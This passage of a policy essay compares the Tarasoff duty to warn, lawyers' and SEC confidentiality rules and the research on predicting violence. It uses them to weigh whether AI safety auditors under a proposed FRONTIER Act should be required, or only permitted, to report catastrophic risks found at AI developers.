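The American Psychiatric Association told the court that therapists' predictions of violence were wrong more often than right. The majority replied that the risk of unnecessary warnings was reasonable given the lives that warnings might save. A warning can rest on weaker evidence than confinement because an unnecessary warning may embarrass a patient and disrupt his treatment, while unnecessary confinement takes away his liberty.

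The majority thought it speculative that a duty would stop patients from speaking openly. Patients already lacked complete secrecy, because a 1965 California law removed the legal privilege from their words if disclosure was necessary to prevent danger. An earlier ruling that let courts compel some disclosures did not appear to have harmed therapy.

Justice Clark, dissenting, predicted "a net increase in violence". He argued that without an assurance of secrecy, some dangerous people would avoid therapy and others would hide their violent thoughts. A warning would also destroy the trust that makes treatment work. Many patients make threats but very few carry them out, so therapists who feared a lawsuit would warn about or confine many people who would never have hurt anyone. Some of those people might then become violent because their treatment had failed.

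Clark's evidence about patients included a survey in which five of every seven people said they would be less open with a psychiatrist if confidentiality were not assured. Such answers are weak evidence of how people actually behave, but the majority also had little evidence for its view.

### What a therapist should have realised

The therapist's duty begins when she determines that a patient presents a serious danger of violence, or when she should have determined it by the standards of her profession. A court therefore asks what a reasonably skilled therapist would have concluded from the same facts. A wrong prediction alone does not make her liable, because competent therapists can disagree and the danger may be obvious only in hindsight.

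Justice Mosk would have imposed the duty only on therapists who actually predict violence, as Moore had. Mosk wrote that making therapists liable for violence they should have predicted would lead into "the wonderland of clairvoyance".

The FRONTIER Act follows Mosk's version, since it requires a referral only after an auditor makes a determination. The majority's version would also cover an auditor who ignored a test result that any competent evaluator would find alarming. But a court would need professional standards to judge the auditor against. Clark thought psychiatry had none for predicting violence, and AI evaluators have few for judging catastrophic risk. The majority's version would work best for obvious failures, such as never reading the results of a pathogen test.

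### Duty, permission and no rule

Johnson, Persad and Sisti (2014), in *The Tarasoff Rule*, sorted the states and the District of Columbia by their rules.

| Rule | Number | If the therapist gives a warning | If she stays silent and the patient attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 34 | The duty helps her defend a claim for breach of confidentiality | The victim or the family can sue |
| Permission | 11 | The law protects her from a claim for breach of confidentiality | The victim or the family may still sue |
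| No rule | 6 | The patient could sue | The victim or the family could sue |

The number of states with a duty depends partly on how one reads the courts. A 2002 survey found only 27, because it left out states such as Georgia, where judges had only signalled that they would impose a duty in a suitable case. The states still differed in January 2026, according to an article from PLUS (2026), an association for professional liability insurers.

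Most states that impose a duty on therapists require an identifiable victim and an imminent threat. Commentators have interpreted "imminent" as anything from a few days to several months, and some advise therapists to focus on whether the patient could carry out the threat. Crane inspectors similarly judge the condition of a worn part instead of predicting when an accident will happen.

Under most of these laws, a therapist can satisfy the duty by giving a warning. *Tarasoff at Twenty-Five* points out that a warning alone is always enough and that no state requires therapists to have a patient confined. The rule is therefore easy to follow, but it may encourage therapists to warn for their own protection when treatment would protect the victim better.

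California has tried to correct this. *No duty to warn in California* (2014) explains that since 2013 therapists there have had a duty to protect the victim but not necessarily to warn anyone. A therapist who warns both the victim and the police gets immunity. If she thinks a warning would make the patient more dangerous, she can take other steps, and is liable only if those steps were negligent. California therapists have a separate duty to report serious threats to the police, according to *Your Duty to Report Serious Threats of Violence*, guidance from CAMFT, an association of family therapists.

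Johnson and colleagues argue that a permission to break confidentiality can leave a professional with a harder decision than a duty would. A permission protects her if she speaks but not necessarily if she stays silent. In one case from Connecticut, which has only a permission, a federal court held that a psychiatrist who learned that a trainee was a paedophile could still have had a duty to the trainee's future patients. Under a clear duty, she at least knows what she must do and has a defence for doing it.

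### Whether the duty costs lives

The economist Griffin Edwards tested Clark's prediction by comparing homicide rates before and after states changed their laws. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, estimated that mandatory laws raised the homicide rate by 0.4 per 100,000 people, or 5%. An earlier version by Edwards (2011), in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, used death certificates from 1981 to 2003 and this basic equation:

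ln(*homicide rate*) = *α* × *duty* + *β* × *permission* + *controls* + *state effect* + *year effect*.

*Duty* is 1 in years when a state requires therapists to act and 0 otherwise, and *permission* is coded the same way. The state effect removes lasting differences between states, and the year effect removes national changes. Edwards also gave each state its own time trend and controlled for unemployment, alcohol taxes, police spending and other influences on crime. The estimate for *α* was about 0.05, which corresponds to the 5% increase.

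Several checks support the result. The estimated effect was about seven percentage points larger when Edwards excluded killings by strangers, which makes sense because the laws mostly concern victims a therapist can identify. The laws had little apparent effect on theft, robbery or manslaughter, and homicides did not rise in the two years before a law passed.

But the effect seems too large. Edwards cites an estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides in Britain. If the American share is similar, killings by this group would have to rise by half to increase the total by 5%. Edwards replies that the laws also affect people they deter from seeking treatment. That enlarges the group, but the laws would still need a dramatic effect on its members.

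The timing of the laws is another problem, because many states adopted them in the second half of the 1980s, when crack cocaine was driving up homicides in some cities much more than in others. Edwards controlled for crack with figures on drug arrests and deaths, but acknowledged that good measures were scarce. California's ruling came before the data begin, so the study can't show what happened after the original case.

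The study also does not measure whether patients avoided therapy or hid their thoughts. Edwards relies on surveys for this, including one from 1993 in which 60% of therapists felt that patients had become at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive information. Edwards admits that therapists had a reason to exaggerate, because they wanted to get rid of the liability.

Research on suicide gives mixed support. Edwards (2013), in *Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide*, found that teenage suicides rose by about 9% in states with duty-to-warn laws but that adult suicides did not. If many adults had abandoned therapy, adult suicides would probably have risen too. Dillbary, Edwards and Vars (2018), in *Why Exempting Negligent Doctors May Reduce Suicide*, suggest that making psychiatrists liable for patients' suicides may also increase suicides, though that is a different kind of liability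 and Edwards worked on both studies.

The homicide study is therefore a reason to take Clark's prediction seriously, but it doesn't establish that the duty causes more deaths. It is even weaker evidence that a permission is safer than a duty. Edwards found no significant effect for permissive laws, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect similar to that of mandatory laws.

### How well clinicians predict violence

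A duty to act on a prediction can help only if the prediction is reasonably good. Clark cited a study of 989 people whom psychiatrists had considered too dangerous for ordinary mental hospitals. After a court ruling moved them to such hospitals, only seven behaved dangerously enough in the following year to be sent back.

Clinicians now seem to do better than that, but not well. *Assessing violence risk in first-episode psychosis* (Whiting, Mallett and colleagues, 2023) followed 1,145 people for a year after English psychosis services assessed them, and 131 committed violence. Clinicians had identified a risk of violence in 167 people, of whom 52 became violent, so about two thirds of the alarms were false. They missed the other 79 people who became violent. Treatment may have prevented violence by some of the people counted as false alarms.

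A structured questionnaire caught 71% of the violent patients, but it flagged more than 400 people, of whom only 22% became violent. That might be acceptable if the response is extra support, but telling the police about everyone flagged would be much harder to justify.

Killings are rarer than other violence and harder to foresee. *Judgments of predictability, preventability and causation of mental health homicides in England* (Deshpande, Sinclair and Baldwin, 2025) examined official inquiries into killings by mental health patients. Of the 105 inquiries that reached a firm view on both whether the killing was predictable and whether it was preventable, 86 concluded that it was neither, and only nine judged it predictable. Few inquiries defined these terms, so the figures are rough. They also leave out any killings that a warning prevented, because the inquiries examined only killings that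 happened.

A duty to warn would have applied to few of these deaths, because in most cases the clinician had no prediction to act on. Poddar was unusual in announcing his plan.

### What lawyers may and must disclose

Rule 1.6(b)(1) of the American Bar Association's model ethics code lets a lawyer reveal a client's confidences as far as she reasonably believes necessary "to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm". According to Flatt's *Disclosing the Danger*, every state allows or requires some disclosure of this kind.

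A few states require lawyers to disclose. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information* (2016) turns the association's permission into a duty. The Vermont Rules of Professional Conduct's *Rule 1.6* (2024) requires disclosure to prevent a crime that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone else. Illinois also requires disclosure, and the Illinois State Bar Association's *Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion* shows how awkward such a duty can be. A lawyer had asked whether he had to tell a court about his client's heroin addiction, because the drug might kill the client. If the rule had only permitted disclosure, he could have weighed the danger against the harm that disclosure would do.

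The American Bar Association's rule once let lawyers break confidentiality only to prevent "imminent" death or serious injury. FindLaw's *Debate over an ABA legal ethics rule underscores lawyers competing obligations* gives the example of a company that dumps plutonium that will take years to reach the groundwater. Under the old wording, the company's lawyer had to keep quiet, however certain the deaths were. The association removed the word "imminent" in the early 2000s. Under the rule's official comment, quoted by the Oregon State Bar, a lawyer may now tell the authorities about toxic waste in a town's water if there is "a present and substantial risk" that people who drink it will become gravely ill.

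The new wording works well for slow harms but less well for unlikely ones. A 1% chance that a model will help kill a million people is an enormous danger, yet those deaths are not "reasonably certain". The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by covering any foreseeable and material risk of a catastrophe, although it keeps the word "imminent" that the lawyers dropped.

After the Enron scandal, the SEC considered going further for lawyers who advise public companies. In November 2002 it proposed that lawyers should in some cases resign and notify the agency if the company did not respond adequately to their warnings about a serious violation. They would have cited only professional reasons for resigning, which would have alerted investigators without revealing what the client had told them. Lawyers objected that clients would stop confiding in them. In January 2003 the SEC offered an alternative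 in which the company would report the resignation, but it adopted neither version. Lawyers must take evidence of violations to senior managers and, if necessary, the board. They may also report some serious violations to the SEC, but do not have to.

The auditors of the same companies have had a duty to report since 1995. The rules differ partly because an auditor's opinion is meant for investors, whereas a lawyer works for the client. Dependence on secrecy can't explain the whole pattern, because therapists depend on it at least as much as lawyers do and most states still give them a duty. Influence over the rules probably matters too, since lawyers largely wrote their own, while courts and legislatures imposed the duty on therapists.

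### The confidentiality argument, premise by premise

Applied to auditors, the argument against a duty has four premises:

1. People at the client speak openly only if they expect secrecy.
2. The auditor needs their openness to find dangers.
3. A duty to report reduces their openness more than a permission does.
4. The dangers she no longer finds outnumber the extra ones she reports.

Therapy patients plausibly speak more openly when they expect secrecy. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this link in 1996, when it recognised a legal privilege for psychotherapy, according to *Defining the Legal Boundaries of Psychiatric Confidentiality*. But a patient's trust can survive a report. Johnson and colleagues cite research in which therapists who had discussed a warning with the patient beforehand said that it helped the relationship or made no difference, while warnings they had not discussed harmed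 it.

A patient who confesses a plan to kill exposes himself, but the person at a company who talks to the auditor is often not the one a report would hurt. A safety engineer who describes an alarming test mainly exposes the managers who ignored it, and she may speak more freely to an auditor who has to report the danger. The managers would probably become more guarded.

A duty to report also gives managers less new reason to hide a danger than the argument suggests. If an auditor has permission to report, managers already know that she might. Under the FRONTIER Act, they would also know that her regular assessment was going to the government within six months. The duty removes their chance to persuade her not to report an imminent danger before then, which gives them some further reason to hide it.

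Guaranteed legal access weakens the premise that an auditor needs the developer to be open more than it weakens the other premises. Poddar's plan existed only in his mind until he told Moore. An AI auditor with a legal right to examine the developer's records and systems can run her own tests, whether or not the managers want to talk.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an auditor would find 80 serious dangers if everyone cooperated. She would find 60 from records and her own tests, and the other 20 only because staff volunteered information. If she is allowed but not required to report, she reports half of what she finds, or 40. If she is required to report, she reports everything she finds, which is still 60 even if staff stop volunteering information.

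Now suppose that she has only an ordinary user's access, and would find 20 dangers herself and 60 through staff. A permission again produces 40 reports, but a duty could produce as few as 20. More generally, let *a* be the number of dangers she can find without the staff's help, *c* the number she finds only with it, and *r* the share she would report voluntarily. If she obeys the duty, it produces more reports than a permission even after the staff fall silent, as long as

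*a* > *r* × (*a* + *c*).

Auditors with legal access still need some openness from the developer. A developer may have millions of test logs, and an auditor could search for weeks without finding the one an engineer could have pointed to in a minute. Managers may also avoid running a test, as the owner of the sausage plant did.

The argument still mostly holds where the developer lets auditors in voluntarily, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done. A company that dislikes a new duty to report could give its evaluators less access or not invite them back. The evaluators would then lose access to the records and systems as well as the conversations.
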